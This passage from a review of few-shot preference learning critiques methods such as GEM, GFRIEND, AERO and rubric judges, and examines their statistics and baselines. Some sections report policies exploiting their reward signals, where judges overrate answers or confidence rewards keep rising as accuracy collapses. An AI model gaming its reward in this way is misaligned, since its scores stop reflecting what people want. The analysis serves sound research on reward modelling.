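That last result is within the few-shot range, but the ensemble starts from PairRM, which had already been trained on about 500,000 preference pairs. AERO also needs labels on 1,024 prompts before it uses the ensemble's disagreement to choose questions. Even then, when Singhal and colleagues checked 6,381 of the ensemble's own labels, only 76.4% matched the annotator's. The annotator was another reward model that always gives the same verdict on the same pair, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works with people who change their minds.

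### How many labels a good choice can save

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, study a simpler problem that allows a proof. There is a fixed pool of pairs, the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the aim is to predict the preferred answer correctly in every pair. Their practical rule asks for the pair with the largest value of

$$D(z) - |\hat\Delta(z)|$$

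where $\hat\Delta(z)$ is the estimated difference in score for pair $z$ and $D(z)$ is its margin of error. Suppose the estimate is 3 ± 2 points for one pair and 0.2 ± 0.5 for another. A rule that looks only at the margin of error asks about the first pair, although the whole interval from 1 to 5 favours the same answer. Zhao and Jun's rule gives the pairs values of −1 and 0.3, so it asks about the second.

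They show the possible saving with $d$ pairs that each test a separate quality. The better answer leads by one point in every pair except the last, where it leads by only $\varepsilon$. A rule that always reduces the widest margin of error spreads the labels almost evenly and needs on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ of them. Their rule stops collecting labels for the easy pairs and needs on the order of $d + 1/\varepsilon^2$. With $d = 20$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is 120 labels instead of 2,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

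Near-ties are worth asking about here because the aim is to order every pair correctly. AERO drops them because it is designed to improve a policy, and confusing two almost equally good answers does a policy little harm. Resolving near-ties also takes many comparisons. An answer with a lead of 0.1 has a 52.5% chance of being preferred, and distinguishing that from 50% with 95% confidence takes about 1,500 independent choices.

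Always choosing the pair with the smallest estimated difference can fail even in Zhao and Jun's setting. In a simulation with 100 pairs and 15 features, this rule did much worse than the other methods, including random selection. It kept selecting hard pairs that shared the same features, which provided little information about the other features. On Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, Zhao and Jun's rule produced the most accurate reward models of the six methods they compared, but they didn't train a policy with any of those models.

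For a more elaborate version of their method, they prove a bound on the number of labels that depends on the particular set of pairs. Its main term grows with

$$\rho^* = \min_\lambda \max_z \frac{z^{\top} H(\lambda)^{-1} z}{\Delta(z)^2}$$

Here $z$ is the difference between the two answers' features, $\lambda$ is the share of labels that each pair receives, $H(\lambda)$ measures how much those labels reveal about the weights, and $\Delta(z)$ is the true difference in score. The ratio is largest for pairs with a small true difference and features that the labels have barely tested. Zhao and Jun also prove that, when the true differences aren't too large, no method can improve on this term by more than constant and logarithmic factors.

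The guarantee is of little use when there are few labels. It requires a warm-up phase before the method starts choosing pairs, and even with only five pairs that each test one quality, the formula for the length of that phase gives more than 380,000 labels at 95% confidence. In their simulation, Zhao and Jun instead used a warm-up of five labels per feature, or 75 for 15 features. A tenant who answers 20 questions would complete that shorter warm-up only if the reward had no more than four features.

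## Does a model's confidence track what people prefer?

AERO sends a prompt to an annotator when its reward models disagree about it. GEM instead treats high model confidence at the end of an answer as a sign that the answer is good. Critics object that confidence reflects only what the model already predicts, which may not be what a user wants.

Most experiments on this question use maths problems, where a program can check the answer. Few test preferences.

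### Training on low entropy alone

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on 35,000 maths prompts and 25,000 coding prompts without using any correct answers. Each model wrote four answers to each prompt and was rewarded only for low entropy, measured either token by token or over the whole answer. The table compares this with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. It gives average accuracies in percent, and ranges cover two versions of a method.

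| Model and task | Before | Low entropy rewarded | Correct answers rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, five maths tests | 24.9 | 41.6–42.9 | 42.1–43.9 |
| Eurus-2-7B-SFT, two coding tests | 22.3 | 26.4–27.0 | 25.4–27.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, five maths tests | 19.6 | 19.9–20.5 | 25.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, individual values | 65.9 | 66.0–66.3 | – |

Lowering entropy helped the Qwen maths model almost as much as using correct answers did, but it hardly helped Llama, which gained six points from correct answers. In the last row, which comes closest to preference alignment, the model reads statements about a person's values and predicts whether that person would identify with a new one. Lowering entropy made almost no difference on this task. Agarwal and colleagues think the model's confidence reflects broad values from pre-training, which are a poor guide to one individual.

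Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, tested a similar reward, called RENT, which favours low average token entropy. They also tried rewarding only the required answer format and, for one model, assigning rewards at random. These are average accuracies over five maths and science benchmarks, in percent:

| Model | Before | Format reward | Random reward | RENT |
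|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 15.2 | 17.0 | – | 20.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.8 | 40.6 | – | 43.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 50.2 | 52.8 | 52.8 | 57.7 |

The format reward alone achieved between a third and three fifths of RENT's gain. The rest of the gain is better evidence that rewarding confidence helps, although on four of the five benchmarks the models trained on the test questions, without the answers. On GSM8K, which had separate training problems, Mistral gained 11 points but Llama only 0.2. Training on the test questions may therefore explain why Llama looks better in this study than in the first.

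Prabhudesai and colleagues also tested which tokens' confidence best predicted accuracy. Confidence over the last part of the response predicted it well, but confidence in the final-answer tokens alone did not. This casts some doubt on GEM's choice to measure final entropy at the tokens that state the answer.

### Scoring answers with a second model

A reward for a model's own confidence can reinforce its mistakes. Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, use a second model as a verifier instead. The first model, the generator, writes several answers, and each answer earns more reward the more probable its tokens are under the verifier. If the reward is the log-probability of the whole answer, its average is

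$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\phi(y \mid x)\big] = -H(\pi_\theta) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_\phi)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the generator, $\pi_\phi$ the verifier and $H$ the entropy of the generator's answers. The second term pulls the generator towards the verifier. The first still rewards the generator for becoming more confident.

This experiment covered open-ended requests. The generators had 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters and trained on UltraFeedback prompts without the preference labels. The main verifier was an instruction-tuned Gemma model. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged answers to 805 AlpacaEval prompts. Models without earlier preference training won 55% to 71% of comparisons with the same models before this training. Two models that already followed instructions well won 52.5% and 53.3%.

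The method also won 44% of comparisons with a model trained by DPO from the same starting point. The DPO model therefore won more often, although Gorbett and Shirazi describe the result as matching DPO.

With Qwen2.5-0.5B as the generator, the win rate was 55.8% using a verifier with random weights, 63.0% using the generator's own probabilities, and 70.0% using the best Gemma verifier. A model's own confidence can therefore improve open-ended answers, at least as judged by LLMs. But this generator had no instruction training, so much of the gain may come from more coherent writing. The additional gain with Gemma comes from transferring what Gemma has learned, including its preferences.

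Text can be false even when a verifier assigns it a high probability. One instruction-tuned generator originally named only Canberra when asked for the capital of Australia. After further training, it falsely added that Canberra was the country's largest city, was on the northern coast and had more than three million inhabitants.

Gorbett and Shirazi also report that their method beat RENT in every comparison, but they write elsewhere in the paper that they didn't run RENT directly, so that result needs confirmation.

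### When the gains turn into losses

Other researchers trained for longer, or tracked accuracy throughout training, and found that the benefits can disappear. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, rewarded Qwen models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters for confidence, measured in three ways. Accuracy on maths generally rose for about 20 updates, or 2,560 problems, and then declined, in some cases to below its starting level, though Qwen2.5-Math kept improving. Most of the early gain came from following instructions better, and reasoning improved little. Models that had already learned to follow instructions gained little or got worse.

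The result therefore depends on when training stops, which Agarwal and colleagues chose using a validation set. GEM starts from a model that already follows instructions, and such models benefited least in the *No Free Lunch* experiments.

Words such as "but", "wait" and "because" became rarer as training lowered entropy. Losing them may do harm, because such words are typical of the high-entropy tokens that mattered most in Wang, Yu and colleagues' training experiments. GEM's bonus for forks might slow their decline.

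One of the three measures, self-certainty, shows how a confidence reward can keep rising after it has stopped being useful. It compares the model's prediction $p$ with a uniform distribution $U$ over the vocabulary $V$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U\,\|\,p) = -\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v \in V}\log\big(|V|\,p(v)\big)$$

In a vocabulary of four tokens, probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give a self-certainty of 2.1. Changing them to 0.9997, 0.0001, 0.0001 and 0.0001 increases self-certainty to 5.5, although the model already chose the first token almost every time. When self-certainty is the reward, training can therefore increase it without improving the answer.

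In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for average self-certainty on maths problems. In the runs they report for Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, self-certainty increased while validation accuracy fell to zero.

To fix this, they reward an answer only if it is more certain than at least three quarters of the other eligible answers to the same prompt. To count as more certain, it must score higher in enough separate bands of tokens, ranging from its most certain to its least certain. At the end of training, Qwen3-1.7B averaged 45.3% over 12 maths and science benchmarks, compared with 39.2% before training and 43.5% for the best checkpoint trained on average self-certainty. Llama gained only 1.5 points. Better use of confidence can therefore delay the decline, but these benchmarks don't test preferences.

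### Random rewards can raise scores too

An improvement after training doesn't prove that the reward contained useful information. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, an algorithm that compares several answers to each prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more probable. Rewarding correct answers raised accuracy on the MATH-500 problems by 29.1 points. Rewarding incorrect answers raised it by 24.1 points, and random rewards raised it by 21.4.

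Shao and colleagues report that such rewards often fail with Llama 3 and OLMo 2. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that the rewards helped a Llama model on only two types of task. GEM is built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so random rewards are less likely to explain its gains than those of a Qwen maths model.

Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to GRPO's limit on each update. A common setting stops rewarding an increase in a token's probability once it is 20% above its previous value. A token at 2% reaches this limit at 2.4%, but for a token at 90% the limit would be 108%, so it never applies. Random rewards can therefore strengthen habits the model already has. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2026) also reports that the limit lowers entropy, but finds that lower entropy alone isn't enough to improve performance.

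Memorized test questions are another possible cause of the apparent gain. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems and Llama-3.1-8B for only 3.8%, according to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026). *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) adds that the official chat format sharply lowers the untrained Qwen model's score, so part of the apparent gain comes from the model adapting to that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that training should at least beat putting a few worked examples in the prompt, which requires no training.

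Memorization can't be the whole explanation, because *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found gains on newly generated problems. The researchers trained two versions of OLMo-2-7B on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. One version came from the end of the model's main pre-training, and the other came after five billion more tokens of selected data. When the later version had written the answers, it gained an average of 13.7 points over 16 runs, while the earlier version gained 2.9.

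The gains varied greatly between runs. When the earlier version had written the answers, the later version gained 4.5 points on average, but one run rose from 13.5% to 80%. Without that run, the average gain would have been about 0.4 points. A single successful run is therefore weak evidence that any reward works, including one based on entropy.

The cause is still disputed, but to show that entropy contributes something, an experiment needs a random-reward control on the same model and task, repeated several times. Prabhudesai and colleagues usefully included a random-reward control on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which RENT beat by 4.9 points.

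### Right answers and matters of taste

In arithmetic, a model's confidence can indicate correctness because correct reasoning leads to the same answer each time, while wrong answers often differ. Suppose a model is asked ten times when a train will arrive if it leaves at 9:40 and the journey takes 95 minutes. Seven attempts might give 11:15, and the other three might give three different wrong times. But a model can be confident and wrong if it makes the same mistake every time, such as treating 95 minutes as one hour and 25 minutes.

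There is no such reason to expect a model's confidence to track taste. A model may write a formal and a friendly letter to a landlord with the same average token entropy, say 0.4. An entropy reward would then score the letters equally, even if the tenant prefers the formal one and a neighbour the friendly one. If the entropies differed, the reward would favour the same letter for both people and be wrong about one of them. The test of individual values by Agarwal and colleagues is consistent with this, though it covers only one model and one task.

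Public preference datasets mix questions of correctness with questions of taste. Many answers lose because they are wrong or ignore an instruction, and others lose because of their tone. Suppose 60% of pairs depend on correctness, and confidence picks the preferred answer in 85% of those and in half of the rest. It would then pick the preferred answer in 71% of all pairs without any ability to recognize taste. GEM's good results on such datasets could arise this way, and so could its results in medicine, where many questions have right answers.

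### Two tests that would decide the matter

The most direct test of GEM's score is to count how often it is higher for the preferred answer in human comparisons kept out of training. About 780 independent pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting a true rate of 55% rather than 50%. The answers in each pair should be similar in length, since GEM's formula can favour long ones. Researchers should report results for pairs about facts and pairs about tone separately. They should also repeat the count after training, because confidence can stop tracking quality as a model learns to be more confident.

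If a model's confidence score predicted people's preferences well on facts and no better than chance on tone, a developer could use it to filter out mistakes but would still need preference labels to teach the model a style.

The second test measures how much the human labels matter. Researchers would swap the preferred and rejected answers in all 3,000 training pairs, train again with nothing else changed, and test on the unswapped preferences. For a Bradley–Terry reward model, the swap has the same effect as replacing $r$ with $-r$ in the loss. A model that learned only from the labels would reverse its rankings, so a preference accuracy of 77% would fall to 23%. If a method still scored close to 77%, its accuracy would come almost entirely from what the model knew before this training.

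A test that swaps the preferred and rejected answers in GEM's training data needs two precautions. GEM uses labelled comparisons to decide when to stop training, so those labels have to be swapped too, or the number of training steps fixed in advance. GEM also begins by imitating the preferred answers. After the swap it would imitate the rejected ones, so any drop in accuracy might come partly from copying poor writing. Using pairs of equally competent answers in different styles would avoid this.

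Zhao and colleagues report neither test for GEM. Others have run related experiments, mainly on maths. Prabhudesai and colleagues measured how well confidence predicts correct answers, but not how well it predicts human choices. Shao and colleagues rewarded incorrect answers, which resembles the label swap, and the Qwen model kept more than four fifths of its gain. When *Reasoning or Memorization?* applied a similar reward to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, accuracy eventually fell. The outcome for GEM could therefore depend on its base model, so results from Qwen can't replace a test on GEM itself.

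## Do the results hold against reward models trained on large datasets?

Most few-shot papers compare their method with others given the same small number of labels. In one such comparison, GEM leads DPO by 12 points on RewardBench. But a developer deciding between 3,000 labels and 300,000 needs a comparison with a good reward model trained on the larger dataset. Few papers make one, and the published scores conflict. A rubric from 70 pairs beats a reward model trained on 26 million when Qwen3-8B is the judge, but trails a heavily trained reward model by about 40 points when Llama-3.1-8B is the judge.

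### What the tests measure

RewardBench shows a judge two answers and measures how often it picks the right one, so guessing scores 50%. Its comparisons cover ordinary chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. In the hard chat pairs, the worse answer often looks better at first glance.

RewardBench 2 is harder than RewardBench. Most of its prompts come with four answers, only one of them correct, so guessing scores about 25%. A judge that ranked the correct answer above each wrong one 90% of the time, independently, would rank it above all three only 73% of the time. Without a rubric, Qwen3-8B scores 92.9% on RewardBench and 74.4% on RewardBench 2.

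Scores from different papers may not be comparable even when the benchmark has the same name. Xie and colleagues report 76.3% for Qwen3-14B on RewardBench 2 without a rubric. *R-Align* (2026), a study of judges that write out their reasoning, reports 87.9% for the same model in what it calls a pairwise evaluation. Choosing between two answers instead of four could explain the difference.

UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4, so they are only indirect evidence of what people prefer. PKU-SafeRLHF has separate labels for the more helpful answer and the safer one, which can differ when a user asks for something dangerous. Zhao and colleagues don't specify which label they used for GFRIEND or GEM.

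Win rates have a similar weakness because the judge is usually a language model. Kim and colleagues started Spread Preference Annotation from GPT-4's labels and tested it on AlpacaEval 2, which also uses a GPT-4 model as the judge. A policy can do well on that test by learning GPT-4's preferences, including any that people don't share.

### Does a more accurate judge train a better policy?

High preference accuracy is useful only if it leads to better answers. The evidence that it does is strongest for best-of-N sampling, in which a policy writes several answers and the reward model picks one. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.87 between reward models' scores on the benchmark and the quality of the answers they pick. Best-of-N sampling is close to what the benchmark tests, because the reward model chooses among finished answers and the policy doesn't change.

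Training is a harder test of a judge than a benchmark is, because the policy can find answers that the judge overrates. *R-Align* trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy separately with two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which had similar benchmark scores. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy kept improving with Qwen3-14B, but with RRM-32B its average score on general tasks, science, code and instruction following collapsed.

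*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found a looser link between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the policy trained with it. Better reward models generally had higher RewardBench scores, but a higher score didn't always lead to a better Arena-Hard result for the policy. The reward model's size mattered more: a model with 7 billion parameters tended to make answers longer, while one with 72 billion kept their length much more stable and gave the best style-adjusted results.

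The order can even reverse. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared judges that check whether a science answer meets each criterion in a rubric. Some were probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal state and output a probability. Another judge wrote its verdicts as text. Agreement with GPT-4o is given as macro-F1, which gives equal weight to criteria that an answer meets and criteria that it fails:

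| Judge | Agreement with GPT-4o | Rubric score of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B probe | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| 1.7B probe | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| 4B probe | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| 8B probe | 0.864 | 0.506 |
| 8B written verdicts | 0.609 | 0.594 |

The policy scored 0.232 before training, so training with any of the judges improved it, but the most accurate judge produced the weakest policy. One possible reason is that the larger probes gave many answers nearly the same high reward, which left the training algorithm little to learn from, since it relies on differences in reward between answers to the same prompt. The comparison isn't exact, because the probes used in training learned from fewer labels than those in the accuracy test.

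There is little evidence that reward models that predict personal preferences more accurately also produce better policies. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) ranked reward models by accuracy and by the quality of the policies trained with them using PPO. The rank correlation was 0.14 when accuracy was measured on a test built from PRISM, 0.03 on one built from Chatbot Arena, and 0.37 on the benchmark's own test. These values are rounded multiples of 1/35, as they would be if the study ranked only six models. With six models, a correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level, so the data can't show whether a link exists.

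Zhao and colleagues tested only GFRIEND's judging accuracy. They didn't train a policy with it, so its usefulness as a reward is still unknown.

### How precise are the scores?

If a test has $n$ independent cases and a model gets a share $p$ of them right, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

To halve the margin, a researcher needs four times as many cases. For some of the main results, it comes to:

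| Result | Cases | Score | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEM, medical preferences | 500 | 78.2% | ±3.6 points |
| GEM against the fine-tuned baseline, MT-Bench | 80 | 68% | ±10 points |
| Rubric from 70 pairs with Qwen3-8B, RewardBench 2 | 1,865 | 80.9% | ±1.8 points |

GEM leads the PPO model by 5.7 points on the medical cases. If the two scores were independent, the margin of error on that lead would be 5.3 points, so the interval would only just exclude zero. Both models judged the same cases, which usually makes the margin smaller. If they disagreed on 20% of the cases, for example, it would be 3.9 points. Zhao and colleagues don't report how often the models disagreed.

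They also report that GEM won 60% of comparisons with the PPO model. If they used the same 80 MT-Bench prompts, the 95% confidence interval is about 49% to 71%, which includes a tie. It is also puzzling that the fine-tuned model, which is the baseline for the MT-Bench win rates, has a win rate of 35% against itself, when one would expect about 50%.

Some of the medical scores can't come from a single run on 500 cases, because every score would then be a multiple of 0.2%. GEM's 78.2% fits, but the 65.3%, 70.1% and 72.5% for the other methods don't. They could be averages over several runs, though the paper mentions none. In GFRIEND's medical comparison, all nine scores are whole percentages. Unless Zhao and colleagues rounded them, the test probably had 100 cases, and the margin of error on GFRIEND's 83% would be 7.4 points instead of 3.3.

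The formula accounts only for the choice of test cases. With few labels, the choice of training pairs matters too, because a different 3,000 might have led to a different result. Neither the GEM nor the GFRIEND paper reports repeated runs or other samples of the training pairs. Xie and colleagues repeated their procedure with five samples, and the weakest of the resulting rubrics beat the best run without a rubric. Cai and colleagues repeated their test of MRM on 20 splits of the PRISM data. The evidence is therefore more reliable for rubrics and for MRM's small gains than for the much larger gains of GEM and GFRIEND.

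### Baselines that lose to the untrained model

A large gain can come from a good method or a poor baseline. The GEM and GFRIEND papers share a base model, a source of training pairs and three tests. Putting their results side by side gives a check that neither paper makes. All figures are percentages, and every trained model had 3,000 pairs:

| Llama-3-8B-Instruct after | Paper | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | RewardBench |
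|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | GFRIEND | 62.9 | 66.4 | 65.0 |
| Bradley–Terry reward-model training | GFRIEND | 46.7 | 44.2 | 61.2 |
| Imitating preferred answers | GEM | 60.2 | 58.1 | 57.4 |
| Reward model and PPO | GEM | 61.0 | 59.2 | 59.8 |
| DPO | GEM | 66.1 | 64.0 | 63.2 |
| GEM | GEM | 77.1 | 74.6 | 75.4 |
| GFRIEND | GFRIEND | 72.4 | 72.1 | 80.4 |

The untrained model that all the methods started from beats the imitation and PPO baselines on all three tests and DPO on two of them. On RewardBench, GEM beats the imitation baseline by 18 points but the untrained model by only about 10. The two papers may have used different prompts for the judge, so the exact differences are uncertain. GEM's comparison also omits GFRIEND, the team's earlier method, which scored five points higher on RewardBench.

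The Bradley–Terry model is the weakest baseline. It scored about 47% on UltraFeedback and 44% on PKU-SafeRLHF, which is worse than random guessing. It also scored below 50% with three other base models, ranging from 43.6% to 47.1%. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because random guessing on 2,000 comparisons would score 46.7% or less only about once in 600 attempts.

These scores could come from a mistake, such as swapped labels or a wrongly formatted prompt, or from a real conflict between the datasets. On RewardBench's hard chat pairs, the Bradley–Terry model scored 58.1% and the untrained model 41.6%. The Bradley–Terry model may have learned to give low scores to superficially appealing answers, which GPT-4 might have rated highly in UltraFeedback. In either case, it isn't a fair example of what an ordinary reward model can learn from 3,000 pairs.

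GEM's maths baseline has a similar problem, and GEM finished well below the published scores of the model it started from, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. After training to imitate the preferred answers, the model solved 40.1% of the GSM8K problems, and GEM raised this to 55.6%. Meta's model card gives 79.6% for the model as released, with eight worked examples in the prompt. On MATH, GEM reached 10.5%, compared with Meta's 30.0%.

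The initial fine-tuning may have damaged the model's reasoning, and GEM may have restored part of it. The scoring could also be responsible, because Zhao and colleagues took each answer from the text after a special final-answer tag, so a correct solution without the tag could count as wrong. GEM might then have gained points by teaching the model to finish in the expected format. Testing the released model with the same prompts and scoring would have distinguished these explanations.

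### Against well-trained reward models

ArmoRM, a reward model that combines scores for several qualities, allows a closer comparison because it also builds on Llama 3 8B. Its published version, trained on far more data, scores 90.4% on RewardBench. When Zhao and colleagues retrained it on their 3,000 pairs, it scored 62.8%, while GFRIEND scored 80.4%. GFRIEND closes nearly two thirds of the gap between ArmoRM's two scores but remains ten points behind the published version, which doesn't support the claim that it performs on a par with models trained on large datasets.

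Small datasets can also produce better reward models than the retrained ArmoRM. Nvidia's HelpSteer2, released in 2024, contains about 10,000 pairs of answers that people rated for five qualities. A reward model trained on it scored 92.0% on RewardBench. That model's base had 340 billion parameters, over 40 times as many as Llama 3 8B, and five ratings of each answer provide more information than one choice between two. The result still shows that ordinary reward-model training can succeed with about 10,000 carefully labelled pairs, given a strong enough base model.

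The rubric from 70 pairs is the only few-shot method here that was tested directly against Skywork-Reward-V2, the most heavily trained of these reward models. With Qwen3-8B, the rubric scores 80.9% on RewardBench 2, compared with 78.2% for Skywork-Reward-V2. The margin of error on that difference is about 2.6 points, nearly as large as the lead, but the rubric also averages higher across four benchmarks, at 84.6% compared with 82.0%.

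A stronger version of Skywork-Reward-V2, built on Llama-3.1-8B, reverses the result. It averages 90.9%, higher than any rubric-guided judge that Xie and colleagues tested, including Claude 4 Sonnet at 88.9% and a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters at 89.3%. On RewardBench 2, it scores 86.5%. Without training on the large dataset, Llama-3.1-8B is a poor judge even with the 70-pair rubric, scoring 45.4%.

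The table puts the main methods next to their most informative comparisons:

| Method | Preference labels | Other supervision | Test | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric | 70 from people | Qwen3-32B writes the rubric, Qwen3-8B judges | RewardBench 2 | 80.9% | Skywork-Reward-V2 on Qwen3-8B, 26 million pairs: 78.2% |
| GFRIEND | 3,000 | Llama 3's earlier preference training | RewardBench | 80.4% | Published ArmoRM: 90.4% |
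| GEM | 3,000 | Llama 3's earlier preference training | RewardBench | 75.4% | Published ArmoRM: 90.4% |
| Spread Preference Annotation | 2,000 from GPT-4 | The model's own labels on 58,000 prompts | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 15.4% | Zephyr, all UltraFeedback labels: 11.8% |
| Confidence-weighted annotator | 30% of each dataset | A small model labels the rest | Win rate over the starting model | 70.6% | DPO on all the labels: 65.1% |
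| FSPO | 9 per new user | 362,000 synthetic examples | Choices of 50 people | 68.2% | Measured against the model before training |
| MRM | About three conversations per new user | Other users' choices, a Skywork reward model | PRISM, new users | 65.2% | One reward model for everyone: 64.2% |
| DeepMind's online training | Under 20,000, simulated | A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro | Win rate | Equal | Offline RLHF, 200,000 simulated labels |
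| AERO | 18,300 from a reward model | PairRM, about 500,000 pairs | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 44.4% | SEA, 27,300 labels: 44.4% |

The 3,000 pairs used for GFRIEND and GEM may not all be human choices. Zhao and colleagues describe their source as human preferences, but Skywork assembled it from several public datasets, and a reward model ranked many of the answers in them. Only the rubric method both used a small, clearly documented set of human labels and beat a reward model trained on millions of pairs, and it did so with a judge that was already good.

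### Preference data in the starting model

Llama-3-8B-Instruct had been through extensive preference training before GEM or GFRIEND used it. According to Meta, its fine-tuning drew on more than ten million human-annotated examples and included PPO and DPO. The 3,000 pairs therefore added to a large body of existing annotation, so results obtained with them can't show how many labels it takes to align a model from scratch.

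The same issue applies to Qwen3. Alibaba trained Qwen3-32B partly with a reward model fitted to human preferences, and trained Qwen3-8B to imitate larger Qwen3 models. Qwen3-8B can therefore inherit preferences without being trained on labelled pairs itself. If chance on RewardBench 2 is 25%, the model scores 49 points above chance without a rubric and 56 points above it with one, so it had nearly nine tenths of its final advantage before the 70 pairs were supplied.

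The hidden preference data behind an existing model matters little to someone adapting it. A clinic can download Llama or Qwen for free, and if 70 labels make the model follow the clinic's standards, the clinic still saves labelling work. The hidden data matters for the broader claim that human preferences are simple enough to learn from a few examples. A direct test would apply each method to both a model with no preference training and its aligned version, then compare the results. Kim and colleagues came close to this test when they found that their method helped Mistral-7B, which had been fine-tuned only on example answers, far more than it helped Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

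The models in these tests are also small or, as of October 2026, several generations old. GEM and GFRIEND used 7- and 8-billion-parameter models released in 2024 or earlier. The rubric study included larger ones, up to Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4o, both released by mid-2025. Newer models might apply a rubric better, but they might also gain less from it. On RewardBench 2, the 70-pair rubric added 6.5 points to Qwen3-8B's score and only 0.2 to Claude 4 Sonnet's.

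### Rubrics and preferences among lawyers

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a rubric captures what a specialist values, which benchmarks of general quality can't show. The study involved 51 practising lawyers and 30 realistic legal tasks, such as preparing questions for jurors or revising a contract clause. The researchers instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to write answers at three levels of quality. For each task, a lawyer either scored three answers with a rubric written by legal experts or compared the same answers in pairs.

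In direct comparisons, the lawyers preferred the answer with the higher intended quality 66.9% of the time. That answer got the higher rubric score in only 54.2% of cases, counting ties as half. The median time was 1.9 minutes for a comparison and 4.7 minutes for scoring one answer with the rubric. On about three quarters of the individual criteria, answers of different quality received the same number of points.

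The better answers were usually longer, which complicates the result. Yang and colleagues generated new versions of the weaker answers to reverse which answer in each pair was longer, and had lawyers judge 300 of these pairs. They estimate that length accounts for about 66% of the preference advantage over chance. Removing that share would lower the 66.9% to about 56%, close to the rubric's 54.2%. But this may overcorrect, since a legal analysis that covers more exceptions is often both longer and better. The rubric scores were also not adjusted for length.

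The study is evidence against adding up rubric points, but it doesn't test the 70-pair method's use of a rubric, where a judge reads the criteria and then compares the answers directly. Yang and colleagues suggest something similar, using the rubric to guide comparisons instead of to score answers. They also didn't derive their rubrics from preferences, so rubrics learned from the lawyers' own choices might have worked better.

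In their data, a lawyer's choice between two quality levels matched the majority choice of the other lawyers in 66.2% of cases, although the lawyers usually saw different versions of the answers. If doctors disagreed as much, a model would be unlikely to match 78% or 83% of individual choices. The high medical scores of GEM and GFRIEND suggest that their comparisons were easier or their labels more regular, which is plausible if simple rules produced some of the labels.

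The timings show why specialists want methods that need few labels. At 1.9 minutes each, 3,000 comparisons would take about 95 hours. Yang and colleagues value their lawyers' time at $125 to $1,000 an hour, depending on where they recruited them, so the 3,000 comparisons would cost about $12,000 to $95,000. Seventy would take a little over two hours and cost about $280 to $2,200.

### What a written verdict costs

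A method that needs fewer labels can take more compute to run. An ordinary reward model needs one pass over each answer, while GFRIEND or a rubric-guided Qwen3 also generates reasoning, often hundreds of tokens long. Pairwise judging adds more compute, since comparing every pair among 16 answers takes 120 comparisons, while a reward model needs only 16 scores. A knockout tournament would need only 15 comparisons but would give less information about the answers that lose early.

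Some of the rubric's results depend on repeated verdicts. On RewardBench 2, Xie and colleagues took a majority vote of ten for each decision, both with and without the rubric. Most of the benefit came from the first five votes, but five votes still require the model to write out its reasoning five times. Xie and colleagues call the one-time compute for learning a rubric from 70 pairs negligible next to the hundreds of GPU-hours needed to train a reward model, but they acknowledge that repeated votes use more compute than a single pass through a reward model. The rubric is therefore likely to take less compute overall for occasional use, while a trained reward model can take less once it has to score millions of answers.

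In the study of probes, the 8-billion-parameter judge took 25.0 hours to write its verdicts up to the same training checkpoint for which the 1.7-billion-parameter probe took 2.3 hours. The judge's time was 10.7 times as long, partly because it is a larger model. The whole training run took only 1.26 times as long with written verdicts, because many judgements ran in parallel and the policy's own computation took time in both cases. The probe needed labels for 500 answers, which GPT-4o supplied for about $2.43.

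A developer can also collect all the written verdicts before training, by having the judge label a fixed set of answers and then training the policy on those labels with DPO, as Xie and colleagues did with their rubric. The judge is then not needed during training, but the policy gets no judgements of the new answers it learns to write.

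## What goes wrong when a reward rests on few comparisons

### Learning the wrong feature

With 20 comparisons, a few irrelevant features will match the labels by luck. Length, format and agreement with the user are harder to rule out than comma use, because they have some real connection with what people choose. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* examined 2,500 pairs from the data behind several widely used reward models. When only one answer in a pair had a structured format such as a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. At that rate, if only one answer in each of 20 pairs has such a format, a preference for lists has a 13% chance of matching at least 16 labels. The chance is 0.6% for a feature unrelated to the choice, such as comma use.

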